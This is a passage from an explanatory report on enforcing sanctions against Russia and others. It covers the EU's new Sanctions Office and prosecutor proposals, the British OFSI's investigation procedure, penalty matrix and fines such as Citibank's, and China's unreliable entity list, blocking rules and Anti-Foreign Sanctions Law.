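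The Commission also runs an online tool through which anyone can report a breach anonymously. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission had received 2,600 reports and passed only about 10 percent of them to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service. This low share could reflect careful sorting, since many anonymous tips are probably worthless. The more serious weakness is that member states have no duty to say what they did with the tips, so the Commission cannot learn whether it is passing on the right ones.

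### How far this applies to financial sanctions

The audit covers trade sanctions and contains no evidence about how many accounts banks failed to freeze or how readily authorities granted licences. Some of its findings probably also apply to financial sanctions, because the same governments enforce both. Prosecutors who lack time for smuggling cases probably lack it for banking cases too. The anonymous reporting tool covers breaches of all EU sanctions, so its weaknesses affect financial cases directly.

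Ambiguous terms could do even more harm in finance. Two honest authorities can disagree about who controls a company under the EU's ownership and control test. The company's accounts could then be frozen in one member state and open in another.

Forum-shopping is harder with bank accounts than with goods. An exporter can choose a border crossing for each shipment, but a listed person cannot move an account once the bank has frozen it. Someone who expects to be listed, or an unlisted company acting for a listed person, can still choose where to bank. Large European banks also tend to screen customers in all their branches against the same lists, and they risk American penalties if they are careless. Enforcement is therefore probably more even among big banks than at customs. It may well be less even among small banks, crypto firms, lawyers and estate agents, whom national authorities supervise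 and who have less reason to fear American penalties.

The auditors also describe a form of evasion that better enforcement would not stop. In "false backfilling", a European company's subsidiary outside the EU makes the banned goods and sells them to Russia. The Brussels Times cites research by the Kyiv School of Economics that found subsidiaries of Western companies had originally produced 44 percent of the goods that reached Russia from countries without sanctions. That figure includes American and other Western firms, so the European share is smaller. The same gap exists for a European bank's subsidiary that is incorporated in, say, Dubai and does no business in the EU.

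### A new office in Brussels

On 18 November 2026, eight days after the audit appeared, the Commission announced an EU Sanctions Office. *EU richtet nach Kritik Sanktionsbüro für besser Umsetzung von Russland-Sanktionen ein* (Hagen, 2026) describes the office as a response to criticism of uneven implementation. The changes take effect on 16 January 2027, according to *Európska komisia zriadila Úrad EÚ pre sankcie* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

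The office will bring together the Commission's experts on designing, applying and enforcing sanctions. The Brussels Times' *EU revamps sanctions strategy with new office and envoy for enforcement* (2026) reports that the office will sit in the Secretariat-General, the department that coordinates the rest of the Commission, and answer to Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services. It will give member states faster guidance, share data with them, and supply economic and technical analysis. El Derecho's *Nueva Oficina de Sanciones de la UE* (2026) says that the office will work on all EU sanctions, including those on Iran and North Korea.

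Much of its work will be to support the EU's sanctions envoy, who tries to persuade other countries not to help Russia evade sanctions. Lars Danielsson, a Swedish diplomat, takes over as envoy from David O'Sullivan on 6 February 2027. The auditors pointed out that the envoy has only diplomatic tools and cannot offer countries money to cooperate.

The Commission organises its own departments, so it could create the office quickly, without a vote by the member states or the European Parliament. But a reorganisation cannot give the Commission new authority, so the office will have limited powers. Its announced tasks do not include investigating or fining companies, and its guidance will be no more binding than the Commission's is now. The EU would have to pass new legislation to change either.

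Faster answers would still help. If a bank in Milan and a bank in Amsterdam both asked who controls the same company, they could get the same answer within days, and most banks would follow it even if it were not binding. The office can do less about a government that does not want to enforce sanctions or has too few investigators.

### A European prosecutor for sanctions cases

In September 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, raised with the member states' ambassadors the idea of letting the European Public Prosecutor's Office take sanctions cases, diplomats told Politico, according to BlackSeaNews's summary of the report. She made no concrete proposal.

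The European Public Prosecutor's Office, based in Luxembourg, investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU budget (Council of the EU, *European Public Prosecutor's Office*). It works across borders but brings its cases in national courts. If its powers were extended to sanctions violations, it could pursue a company that supplies Russia through three member states in a single case. It could also act where a national prosecutor had other priorities or the government was friendly with the target.

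Article 86(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, to extend the powers of the European Public Prosecutor's Office to serious cross-border crime. The leaders must decide unanimously, after obtaining the European Parliament's consent and consulting the Commission. The EU would then also have to amend the regulation that governs the office. A reluctant government could therefore veto the reform that could best deal with it, just as it could veto the sanctions themselves.

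It also would not remove every national difference. Denmark does not take part in the Prosecutor's Office. The office would also depend on national criminal law, so gaps would remain in states that have not transposed Directive 2024/1226. It already had 3,602 investigations under way in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU appoints two new European prosecutors as reshuffle tackles €67b fraud* (2026). Without more staff, sanctions cases would have to compete with fraud cases.

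Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, is open to Kallas's idea but thinks it misses the main problem. He argued in June, according to BlackSeaNews, that the EU has enough legal instruments but is not good enough at gathering information and checking compliance. He is probably right about finance. A prosecutor can act only on breaches that a bank, an informer or an official has noticed, and the idea would not give national authorities more people to look for them.

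## How does Britain's sanctions office investigate and fine?

In Britain one office, OFSI, does much of the work that EU member states divide among finance ministries, central banks and police. It licenses payments from frozen accounts, receives banks' reports, investigates breaches and imposes fines. OFSI is part of the Treasury, which administered asset freezes before OFSI existed but could not fine anyone for breaking them. It had to leave breaches to prosecutors, who rarely brought a case. In its July 2015 budget the government promised to enforce financial sanctions more fully and to raise the penalties. OFSI opened in March 2016, and Parliament gave it the power to fine a year later.

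OFSI can fine only for breaches committed since its power to do so took effect in April 2017. When it fined the bank Standard Chartered over a series of loans, it could count only the 21 made since then, according to BCLP's *OFSI the UK's hitherto slumbering regulator finally bares its teeth*.

### Who does what

The Foreign Office chooses the targets of most British sanctions and publishes their names. OFSI used to keep a separate list of everyone whose assets were frozen. Its *UK financial sanctions* (2020) set a target of copying new names into that list within one working day. OFSI closed the list on 28 January 2026. Banks now check only the UK Sanctions List, according to the update log of OFSI's *Financial sanctions general guidance* (2024).

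Separate bodies enforce trade sanctions. The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI), which opened in October 2024 within the Department for Business and Trade, enforces bans on services and on moving sanctioned goods overseas. OTSI says it has also licensed exports of sanctioned goods since 27 April 2026. HMRC, the tax and customs authority, polices goods that cross the British border and investigates crimes involving them. The Department for Transport deals with ships and aircraft. The National Crime Agency investigates serious crime, including deliberate breaches of financial sanctions.

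One deal can involve several of these bodies. If a British company ships banned machine parts to a listed Russian firm and accepts payment, HMRC would deal with the parts and OFSI with the payment. The bodies also work together. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the National Crime Agency, OFSI and the Foreign Office issued a joint alert on 31 August 2026 about A7, a payment network based in Kyrgyzstan and Russia that helps Russia evade sanctions.

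### The power to fine

Section 146 of the Policing and Crime Act 2017 lets OFSI fine anyone it finds, "on the balance of probabilities", to have breached a financial sanction, meaning that the breach more likely happened than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but can lead to up to seven years in prison. OFSI can also fine a company's directors or managers personally if they agreed to the breach or caused it by neglect.

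At first OFSI also had to show that the offender knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking sanctions. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament removed this requirement for breaches from 15 June 2022 onwards. When OFSI fined Deutsche Bank's London branch in May 2026 over transfers to a company that a listed party owned, it did not count a payment made before that date as a breach, according to Duane Morris' *OFSI Fines Bank £165,000 For Processing Transfers* (2026). What the offender knew can still raise or lower the fine, and prosecutors must still prove knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

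The maximum fine is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, which is harsh on small breaches and fairly lenient on large ones. OFSI could in theory impose a fine of ten times the value of a £100,000 payment, but the maximum for £20 million in payments is £10 million. OFAC, by contrast, could have fined Adani twice the value of its payments.

The government wants to double the maximum fine to £2 million or the full value of the breach, whichever is greater, and reports conflict on whether it has already done so. HM Treasury's press release *UK leads way in disrupting shadowy Russian sanctions evasion network* (31 August 2026) announced "penalties upped" for those involved in breaches. The Ukrainian news site Censor.NET then reported the increase as fact in *UK has doubled fines for breaching sanctions against Russia*.

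But the ceiling is set in an Act of Parliament, so doubling it requires legislation, as A&O Shearman's *OFSI updates financial sanctions enforcement framework* notes. Travers Smith's *UK Sanctions Update* specifies primary legislation, which means a new Act. After the Citibank fine in September, Duane Morris' *UK – OFSI imposes fine of £4.73m on investment bank* still described the increase as "plans", so the old ceiling was probably still in force that month.

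### Who owns or controls a company

As of 2022, the British ownership and control test in the Russia Regulations defined ownership as holding more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, or having the right to appoint or remove most of the board. An oligarch with exactly half the shares would meet the American and EU ownership thresholds but not the British one.

The control test could still cover that oligarch's company. It is met if one could reasonably expect the listed person to be able, by whatever means, to have the company run as he or she wishes in most cases or in significant respects. The courts have struggled with this wording. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal suggested in passing that Vladimir Putin, who is listed, might control every company in Russia. The next month, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge read the test more narrowly, as covering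 influence a person already has, not influence he could acquire.

OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026) suggests that a bank looking for signs of control can check whether the listed person has recently sold shares, who paid for them, and whether the price was realistic. The bank can also check whether trusts, relatives or associates hold the remaining shares, whether the listed person still lends the company money or guarantees its debts, and whether an option lets that person buy the shares back.

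Thorough research in good faith can reduce a fine or persuade OFSI not to impose one, but it is not a complete defence. A bank that reaches a reasonable but wrong answer has still committed a breach. The bank must also prove that its research was adequate.

### What counts as a British link

British financial sanctions apply to British people and companies wherever they are, and to foreigners for anything they do in the UK. On 12 November 2026 OFSI published a factsheet for overseas businesses, *What are UK financial sanctions?*, which warns that foreign authorities may have their own sanctions, so a correspondent bank may refuse a payment that British law allows.

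The foreign branch of a British company is part of that company and must comply. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate foreign company, so it needs some other connection to Britain, which OFSI calls a "UK nexus". According to the enforcement guidance, this might exist if:

- someone in Britain directs what the subsidiary does;
- the payment uses clearing services in the UK;
- the deal involves insurance or another financial product bought on a British market.

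Suppose a trader in Dubai pays a Turkish supplier in sterling. The payment normally moves between accounts at banks in Britain, much as Adani's dollars moved between accounts in the United States, so OFSI could claim a link to Britain. It could most easily pursue the British bank that handled the money, because OFSI's fines are civil debts and the Treasury would struggle to collect one from a Dubai trader with no assets in Britain.

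None of these examples amounts to secondary sanctions, since each involves a real connection to Britain. The Foreign Office does try to influence foreigners without such a connection. *New guidance for non-UK businesses* announced Foreign Office advice on avoiding complicity in sanctions evasion, with separate guides for countries including Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

### From report to penalty

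Banks and certain other firms must report suspected breaches, including their own, to OFSI, which also decides their licence applications. OFSI can also demand information from anyone. It can impose a fixed fine of £5,000 or £10,000 for ignoring such a demand, reporting late or breaking the terms of a licence.

OFSI rewrote its procedure for larger cases on 9 February 2026. A typical investigation of a company now goes as follows:

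1. OFSI usually tells the company that it is under investigation. The company has 15 business days to ask to join the Early Account Scheme, under which it investigates itself and submits a full account, normally within six months. OFSI may insist that outsiders, such as a law firm, do the work.
2. OFSI decides whether a breach occurred and how serious the case is.
3. If it wants to impose a fine, it calculates a baseline, which is the fine before discounts, and subtracts any discounts that the company has earned.
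4. It sends a notice of intention, which explains the proposed fine. The company has 30 business days to object in writing.
5. The two sides can use the same 30 days to negotiate a settlement. A company that settles gives up its right to a review or an appeal, but it can comment on the case summary that OFSI will publish.
6. A company that does not settle can ask a Treasury minister to review the fine, although the minister may leave this to a senior official. It can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a court that can cancel the fine or change the amount.

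To judge seriousness, OFSI first rates the severity of the breaches. It considers their value, the harm they did, how important the particular sanctions are to British policy, and whether anyone deliberately evaded them. It then rates the offender's conduct, including what it knew, how well it managed its risks and whether it repeated the offence. The two ratings together give a level from 1 to 4:

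| Conduct | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Neutral | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Aggravating | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

OFSI will probably issue a private warning in a Level 1 case, and publish an account of the breach without imposing a fine in a Level 2 case. At Level 3 it will probably impose a fine, with a baseline of up to 75 percent of the legal maximum. At Level 4 the baseline is likely to be between 75 and 100 percent, unless OFSI refers the case for criminal investigation. OFSI can depart from the table when the facts justify it.

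A company can earn up to 30 percent off the baseline penalty for voluntarily disclosing the breach and cooperating, up to 20 percent for giving an early account of it, and 20 percent for settling in time. OFSI adds the discounts together, so the largest possible reduction is 70 percent. Under the previous guidance, disclosure alone could earn up to 50 percent. The change shifts some of the incentive from disclosing a breach to helping resolve the case quickly. *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (Firth and O'Connor, 2026) reports that OFSI imposed its first penalties under the settlement scheme in May 2026.

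### Citibank's 970 payments

On 11 August 2026 OFSI fined the London branch of the American bank Citibank £4,732,830.58. According to OFSI's penalty notice, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), 970 payments worth £19,720,127.43 breached sanctions. Most date from February to November 2022, when Britain was adding Russian names to its sanctions list faster than the bank could check them. Citibank London was particularly exposed because it had Russian clients, held accounts for Russian banks and handled payments for Citi's Russian subsidiary.

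The notice sorts the breaches into eight groups. The figures below come partly from a summary in Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI penalizes Citibank £4.7 million for Russia sanctions breaches* (2026).

| What went wrong | Payments | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Citibank left open the accounts of companies that listed parties owned or controlled, or took its own charges from them | 749 | £12.0 million |
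| Software chose listed correspondent banks from an unchecked list | 19 | £26,000 |
| Payment messages identified listed banks only by a code | 165 | £729,000 |
| Citibank London joined the payment chain after screening | 14 | £4 million |
| Citibank sent returned payments towards listed banks | 6 | £1.2 million |
| Staff mishandled alerts or licences | 9 | £500,000 |
| Citibank returned an interest payment that it should have frozen | 1 | £1.5 million |
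| Citibank handled payments linked to a person listed for corruption | 10 | £300,000 |

These figures add up to slightly more than the official totals, perhaps because a few payments belong to two groups.

The first group includes 11 companies that belonged to one sanctioned Russian. Citibank was slow to restrict their 24 accounts, and 242 payments worth about £5.9 million went through. Of that sum, £4.3 million moved within 24 hours of the sanctions listing. OFSI treated the timing as strongly mitigating, but it still counted the payments because more followed over the next few weeks. Citibank's screening software had produced so many possible matches that some waited weeks for a final check.

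In May 2022 Citibank made matters worse by changing its instructions to staff. Until then, staff had to request a restriction on any suspicious account when they passed it on for a final decision. Under the new instructions, they needed evidence that a listed person owned at least 50 percent of the company before requesting one. As a result, the bank blocked fewer innocent customers' accounts during its checks. But British law also freezes the assets of companies that a listed person controls without owning, and those companies' accounts could now stay open until the investigation ended.

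The group also includes 29 entities that the listed Russian shipping company Sovcomflot owned or controlled. The company appeared as "Sovcomflot" on the official list but as "PAO Sovcomflot" in Citibank's records, with the Russian abbreviation for a public company. The software treated these as different names and raised no alert, and 328 payments worth about £5.4 million went through.

Citibank's account restrictions stopped customers from taking money out but did not fully freeze the accounts, because the bank could still deduct its own fees and corrections. It did so 177 times.

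### Where screening fails in correspondent banking

Four of the eight groups, covering 204 payments worth about £6 million, directly concern correspondent banking. In a simple case, a bank checks the names of the payer and the recipient, but in correspondent banking it must also check every bank between them, and that chain can change while the payment is under way.

Citibank made two mistakes that even a perfect check of every customer's name would not have caught. Its payment software automatically chose some of the intermediate banks from an internal list that nobody had compared with the sanctions list. In other cases, the payment message gave a bank's identification code but not its name, and Citibank had not yet added the newly listed banks' codes to its screening system.

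The 14 payments worth £4 million show how easily a payment can acquire a British link. Citibank London joined the payment chain only after the bank had screened these payments. Its involvement brought them under British sanctions, but staff did not notice that they now had to consider a listed party. The customers need not have had any other connection to Britain.

The six returned payments, worth £1.2 million, were headed for two listed Russian banks, Rosbank and Gazprombank. The return instructions named only the next bank in the chain, so the screening missed the listed banks beyond it.

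Returning money can therefore breach an asset freeze. Citibank made a similar mistake as the paying agent for some notes, a kind of bond, whose issuer was owned by a listed person. It received an interest payment in November 2022, then rejected the money and returned it in February 2023. OFSI decided that this indirectly made about £1.5 million available to the listed person. When an asset freeze applies, a bank has to hold the money, even if refusing a suspicious payment seems more cautious.

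### How OFSI calculated the fine

OFSI found no evidence that the branch meant to break sanctions, according to FStech's *Citi fined £4.7m for UK sanctions breaches involving Russia*. But it rated the severity as high and the conduct as aggravating, according to City AM's *Citibank hit with £5m fine for violating UK sanctions on Russia*. Together, those ratings put the case at Level 4, the highest level. OFSI also counted the bank's late reports against it. The bank took more than six weeks to report frozen assets on 53 occasions, including 11 on which it took 518 days, according to AML Watcher's *Citibank's £4.7M OFSI Fine Exposes Gaps in Sanctions Screening and Payment Controls* (2026).

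The published figures make it possible to reconstruct the calculation:

1. The maximum fine was half of £19,720,127.43, or about £9,860,064.
2. The baseline was £7,888,050.97, which is 80 percent of the maximum and so falls within the range for Level 4.
3. Citibank earned a discount of 20 percent for disclosure and cooperation, and another 20 percent for settling, as O'Donoghue, in *Citibank fined £4.7m over Russia sanctions breaches*, reports. The two add up to 40 percent, or £3,155,220.39.
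4. The remaining 60 percent of the baseline is the final fine, £4,732,830.58.

If OFSI had applied the second discount to the amount left after the first, Citibank would have paid 64 percent of the baseline, about £316,000 more than it did.

Citibank did not get the full 30 percent discount for disclosure because it had not found all the breaches. It reported most of them voluntarily, but Duane Morris notes that the bank was unaware of £6.9 million of them, about a third of the total value, until OFSI began asking questions.

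The settlement discount depended on settling quickly. OFSI sent its notice of intention on 15 June 2026, and talks began on 1 July. The two sides settled on 11 August, the last of the 30 business days if 1 July counts as the first. By then most of the breaches were about four years old.

The fine was 24 percent of the value of the payments. If Parliament doubles the ceiling, the same percentages would give a fine of about £9.5 million. Either sum is small for one of the largest American banks. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, and OFSI refuses to keep a company's name secret in return for a settlement.

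## Does Britain's single office enforce better than the EU's many authorities?

OFSI publishes yearly figures on its work, which makes it easier to judge than the EU's authorities. In the year to April 2025, according to its annual review, OFSI recorded 394 new suspected breaches of financial sanctions and took 57 enforcement actions. It had 240 investigations open at the end of the year. Only two of the 57 actions were fines, of £15,000 and £465,000.

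Of the 57 actions, 32 concerned counter-terrorism sanctions, which a specialist team handles. Those 32 actions included publicly naming three charities that had ignored requests for information. The other 25 were 23 warning letters, one of which came with a referral to the firm's regulator, and the two fines.

Most cases end without any action. OFSI closed 214 cases that year, excluding counter-terrorism. In 107 of them it found no breach or nothing worth recording. In another 76 it wrote to say that it would take no further action. OFSI argues that long investigations of minor cases would be disproportionate. That is reasonable, but it means OFSI closed more than a third of the cases without deciding whether a breach had occurred.

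Firms and others holding frozen assets reported a total of £37 billion to OFSI for 2024, up from £24.4 billion the year before. This included £22.5 billion of Russian assets and £13 billion of Libyan assets, and some of the assets were held abroad. The total measures only the money covered by the freezes, so it doesn't show how much escaped them.

OFSI did not give its staff numbers or budget in the review, so it is hard to tell whether 240 investigations is a heavy load. It said it had hired outside lawyers to speed up cases, using money from the government's Economic Deterrence Initiative.

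### Fines since 2019

OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement* lists every fine up to March 2026. The table adds three that OFSI imposed later in the year.

| Year | Fines | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | £161,341 | Telia Carrier, £146,341 |
| 2020 | 2, both on one bank | £20.47 million | Standard Chartered, £20.47 million |
| 2021 | 2 | £86,393 | TransferGo, £50,000 |
| 2022 | 2 | £45,000 | Hong Kong Wines and Spirits Competition, £30,000 |
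| 2023 | 0 | £0 | None |
| 2024 | 1 | £15,000 | Integral Concierge Services, £15,000 |
| 2025 | 4 | £922,750 | Herbert Smith Freehills' Moscow office, £465,000 |
| 2026, to August | At least 5 | At least £6.4 million | Citibank, £4.73 million |

Standard Chartered had lent money to a Turkish bank mostly owned by Russia's Sberbank. OFSI first sought £31.5 million, according to Taylor Wessing (2020), but a Treasury minister reviewed the case and cut the total by about a third. Even after the cut, this case accounts for 92 percent of the money OFSI demanded in fines up to March 2026.

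Over the next four years, from 2021 to 2024, OFSI imposed only £146,393 in fines, almost exactly the amount it had fined a single telecoms company in 2019.

The fines of 2025 and 2026 are larger and mostly concern payments made soon after the invasion of Ukraine. The Moscow office of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills made six payments worth £3.9 million to sanctioned parties while closing in a hurry. In June 2026 OFSI issued its first fine for circumvention, just over £1 million, to Sabre Global Technologies, which runs a booking system for airlines. According to HM Treasury's *UK issues largest penalty for financial sanctions breaches*, Sabre kept serving Ural Airlines for seven months after Britain sanctioned the Russian carrier. When Sabre's British bank blocked the airline's payments, Sabre asked for a test payment to an account outside Britain.

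The Citibank fine, two months later, accounts for almost three quarters of the 2026 total, so the increase could easily reverse next year. OFSI's fines also remain tiny by American standards. In 2025 they totalled £922,750, while OFAC announced penalties and settlements of more than $265 million.

### Penalties for trade breaches

OFSI's fines are only part of the British record, because other bodies punish breaches of trade sanctions. In June 2026 HMRC announced that a Scottish energy company, Petrofac Facilities Management, had paid £569,157 in a compound settlement, in which HMRC accepts money instead of prosecuting. The company had supplied banned goods and related technical help in 2022 and 2023 to people connected with Russia, and had reported itself, according to Duane Morris.

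HMRC used to keep secret the names of companies that settled over sanctions or export controls. Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes Petrofac as the first such company HMRC has named. HMRC said that naming companies brings it into line with other enforcers.

In one of the earlier, anonymous settlements, an exporter paid £1.16 million in May 2025. The UK government's *Sanctions enforcement action* lists settlements over Russia that total about £2.5 million from August 2022 to May 2025. OFSI's fines from 2022 through 2025 total less than £1 million, so counting only those would miss most of the money.

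The newer trade sanctions office, OTSI, had not fined anyone by the end of March 2026. In the year to that date, it received 178 reports of possible breaches and closed 104 cases (OTSI, 2026). It found no breach in 41 of these and passed 40 to HMRC, some of them for possible prosecution. Its powers cover only breaches since 10 October 2024, and it had several investigations at an advanced stage, so it is too early to judge from the lack of fines how strict it will be.

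### Targets for 2026 to 2029

In April 2026 OFSI published a three-year strategy built around four verbs: promote, enable, respond and change. In practice this means explaining the rules, making lawful business easier, acting on breaches, and learning from experience. HSF Kramer, the successor to the law firm whose Moscow office OFSI fined, lists several indicators that OFSI will report on in its annual reviews:

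- half of the licensing cases it closes should take no more than six months;
- staff should submit 90 percent of new investigations for a decision within 18 months;
- OFSI should publish something jointly with a foreign partner every quarter.

OFSI also promised to raise the share of its cases that start from intelligence each year, according to Law360.

OFSI's licensing target is modest compared with that of the British unit that licenses exports, which HSF Kramer notes has aimed to decide 70 percent of applications within 20 working days. But OFSI has had long backlogs, and Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, says the target is apparently OFSI's first public commitment on licensing times.

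The 18-month target would be a real improvement. Sabre reported itself on 31 October 2022, and OFSI did not send its notice of an intended fine until 16 January 2026, according to Steptoe. That took more than 38 months, even though Sabre cooperated fully. However, the target applies only to new investigations and covers only the time until staff submit a case, not any objections, settlement talks or appeal that follow. OFSI could also meet it by closing difficult cases early without deciding whether there was a breach.

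The promise on intelligence will be hard to judge because the starting point is unclear. OFSI's review gives two counts of the cases in 2024-25 that did not come from self-reports, 180 in one part and 151 in another. Many of those probably came from banks reporting their customers, which is useful but is not the same as OFSI finding breaches itself. None of these targets measures the share of breaches that OFSI detects, which matters most.

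### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The EU has no common enforcement statistics to compare with OFSI's. Directive 2024/1226 now requires member states to collect figures, but these will help only if governments count in the same way. OFSI counts a warning letter as an enforcement action, for example, so a country that reported only court judgments would appear much less active than Britain.

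A table of fines also leaves out criminal punishment, such as the prison sentence of nearly four years given to the Finnish exporter. Britain prosecutes too, but rarely. The National Crime Agency won its first convictions for breaches of financial sanctions on Russia only in 2025.

The number of recorded cases depends heavily on who reports them. Of the 394 suspected breaches that OFSI recorded in 2024-25, 214 were self-reports, and 142 concerned financial services, where firms have a legal duty to report. If two countries each had 100 breaches, and banks reported 80 in one and 20 in the other, the first would appear to have the bigger problem, although its authorities would know about far more of its breaches. OFSI's caseload was 473 in 2022-23, and the fall since then could mean that firms were complying better or that they were reporting less.

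OTSI warns against using its case numbers alone to measure how well trade sanctions work or how common breaches are.

### How the two systems compare

Britain's clearest advantage is consistency. The auditors found that exporters in the EU can shop around for a less strict member state, whereas British banks all answer to OFSI. British bodies still differ from one another, though. Until June 2026, a company that broke trade sanctions could pay HMRC and stay anonymous, while one that broke an asset freeze could expect OFSI to publish its name and the fine.

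A single office can also combine information more easily. In March 2026 OFSI fined an Apple subsidiary £390,000 over two payments. That spring it fined Deutsche Bank's London branch £165,000 for processing two payments of the same amounts to the same Russian company. Firth and O'Connor infer that these were probably the same payments, although OFSI has not confirmed it. If the payer and the bank had answered to authorities in two EU states, each authority might have seen only half the case.

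OFSI also works closely with the US Treasury. The two signed an information-sharing agreement in 2024-25, and OFAC has sent officials to work at OFSI. But OFSI still relies on others to notice breaches. Deutsche Bank's screening failed because its outside data supplier had no record of who owned the Russian company, according to Burness Paull (2026). OFSI would have the same problem if it relied on the same data.

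There is no good evidence that Britain investigates faster. The Sabre and Citibank cases both took years, and OFAC can be just as slow. No comparable figures exist for EU authorities. Britain can list a target faster because the Foreign Office does not need the consent of 26 other governments, but that advantage has little to do with OFSI.

Deterrence looks weak in both Britain and the EU, at least for banks. OFSI imposed two fines in a year when it closed 214 cases. In September 2025 it only published a report on how Vanquis Bank had left a listed person's account open for eight days, during which the customer withdrew money. Some EU states imprison offenders, which should deter an exporter more than a fine on the company. But few of those sentences concern banking, and a large European bank probably still worries more about OFAC than about its own government.

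It is easier to hold someone responsible in Britain than in the EU. If OFSI misses its targets, Parliament can question the Treasury, just as a parliamentary committee questioned the trade minister and officials in February 2026 about OTSI's work. The Standard Chartered case shows that a ministerial review can change a fine substantially, but the minister belongs to the same department as OFSI, and a large bank may get a sympathetic hearing more easily than a small firm. In the EU, no single body is accountable for a breach that two national authorities each left to the other.

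### Does centralisation explain the difference?

The case for a central office rests partly on expertise. Working out who controls a company through trusts, relatives and loans is specialist work, and one team that does it every week should become better at it than 27 teams that do it occasionally. A central office also prevents evaders from seeking out a laxer authority.

Britain's history supports the opposing view, that resources and political will matter more than having a single office. Central control by the Treasury achieved little before OFSI gained the power to fine. From 2021 to 2024 OFSI used that power five times, for small sums. In the first eight months of 2026, its fines totalled more than forty times as much as in those four years combined.

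OFSI was equally centralised in both periods, so centralisation cannot explain the increase. By the second period, Parliament had removed the need to prove what the offender knew, ministers had ordered a review of enforcement and provided more money, and OFSI had begun to offer discounts for settling. Cases arising from the 2022 invasion had also had time to progress, which would probably have raised the total under any system.

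The amount of enforcement seems to depend on money, legal powers and political interest, while centralisation makes it more even. Unevenness is a much bigger problem for the EU than it ever was for Britain, so a European office with the power to fine could achieve more than OFSI's modest record suggests. But it would also make enforcement more dependent on one institution's continued interest. If one EU government loses interest in sanctions today, prosecutors in the other member states can carry on, whereas in Britain the Treasury could halt most civil enforcement of financial sanctions if it lost interest.

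## What sanctions and anti-sanctions laws does China have?

China has written most of its sanctions law since 2020, largely in response to foreign sanctions on Chinese companies. Some of these rules sanction foreign targets directly, as EU and British listings do. Others, like the EU's blocking rule, forbid people to obey another state's sanctions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 and a decree of April 2026 do both.

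In China, most sanctions decisions fall to a "working mechanism", a standing group of ministries, rather than to a single office like OFSI. The lead ministry varies from one set of rules to another. The legislature passes laws, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues decrees under them, and individual ministries issue rules that rank below both.

### The unreliable entity list

The government announced the Unreliable Entity List in May 2019, and the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) published the rules for it in September 2020. The *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) give two grounds for listing a foreign company, organisation or person. One is endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The other is cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese business, in violation of normal market principles, and seriously damaging it.

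A group of ministries, with its office in the Commerce Ministry, decides which foreign companies to list. It can investigate first, and the company may defend itself during the investigation. It can also list a company without investigating if it considers the facts clear.

The group can ban a listed company from trading with China or investing there, bar its staff from entering the country, revoke their work permits and fine the company. The Provisions don't mention freezing assets, but they do allow "other necessary measures". The Chinese law firm JunHe warns that these measures may be more severe than they sound. The Commerce Ministry alone might not have the authority to freeze assets, but other departments do, and they may belong to the group.

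When the group lists a company, it can set a deadline for the company to change its behaviour. No measures apply before the deadline, and the group must delist a company that corrects its actions and remedies the consequences in time. Any other listed company can apply for removal, but the group can refuse. Chinese firms that need to trade with a listed company can ask for permission.

A company can also get relief through its government's negotiations with China. China has suspended measures against American firms that it listed in April 2025, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, to carry out what it agreed in trade talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

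### The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules

The blocking rules of January 2021 deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. They cover American sanctions on a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil, for example, but not an American ban on selling chips to China, which involves no third country.

A Chinese company that faces such a restriction must report it to the Commerce Ministry within 30 days, according to China Justice Observer's translation of the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). A group led by the ministry then considers whether the foreign measure violates international law and how much it could harm China or Chinese companies. If the group finds the measure unjustified, the ministry can issue a prohibition order, which forbids people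 to recognise, carry out or obey the measure.

The order does nothing to the foreign government. It works on those who might obey that government:

- A Chinese company that breaks the order can receive a warning and a fine.
- A Chinese party that suffers because someone else obeyed the foreign law can sue that person or company for damages in a Chinese court.
- If a foreign court rules on the basis of the blocked law, a Chinese party that loses money can sue whoever benefited from the ruling.

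The power to fine covers only Chinese citizens and organisations, so a bank in London could face a lawsuit but not a fine. If the bank had a subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai, the subsidiary would presumably count as Chinese and could face both.

A Chinese company can apply for an exemption from the order, giving its reasons and the scope it needs, and the ministry must answer within 30 days. People harmed by an exempt company's compliance with the foreign law can't claim damages from it. A company that obeys the order and suffers heavy losses abroad may get government support, but the rules don't guarantee it. The group can also suspend or withdraw the order. The ministry issued its first order in May 2026, more than five years after it made the rules.

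Article 15 of the rules exempts foreign measures if a treaty or international agreement to which China is a party provides for their reach across borders. If China joined an AI agreement that provided for sanctions that reach across borders, it could not use these rules to block them.

### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

China's main power to freeze foreigners' assets comes from the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which the legislature's Standing Committee passed on 10 June 2021. The basic condition, set out in Article 3, is that a foreign state has violated international law to contain or suppress China, imposed discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations, and interfered in China's internal affairs.

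Departments of the State Council can then put anyone who directly or indirectly helped to draft, decide or implement the restrictions on the countermeasure list. They can also act against a listed person's spouse and immediate relatives, a listed organisation's senior managers and controllers, and organisations that listed parties control or help to run. The Foreign Ministry or another department announces the decision.

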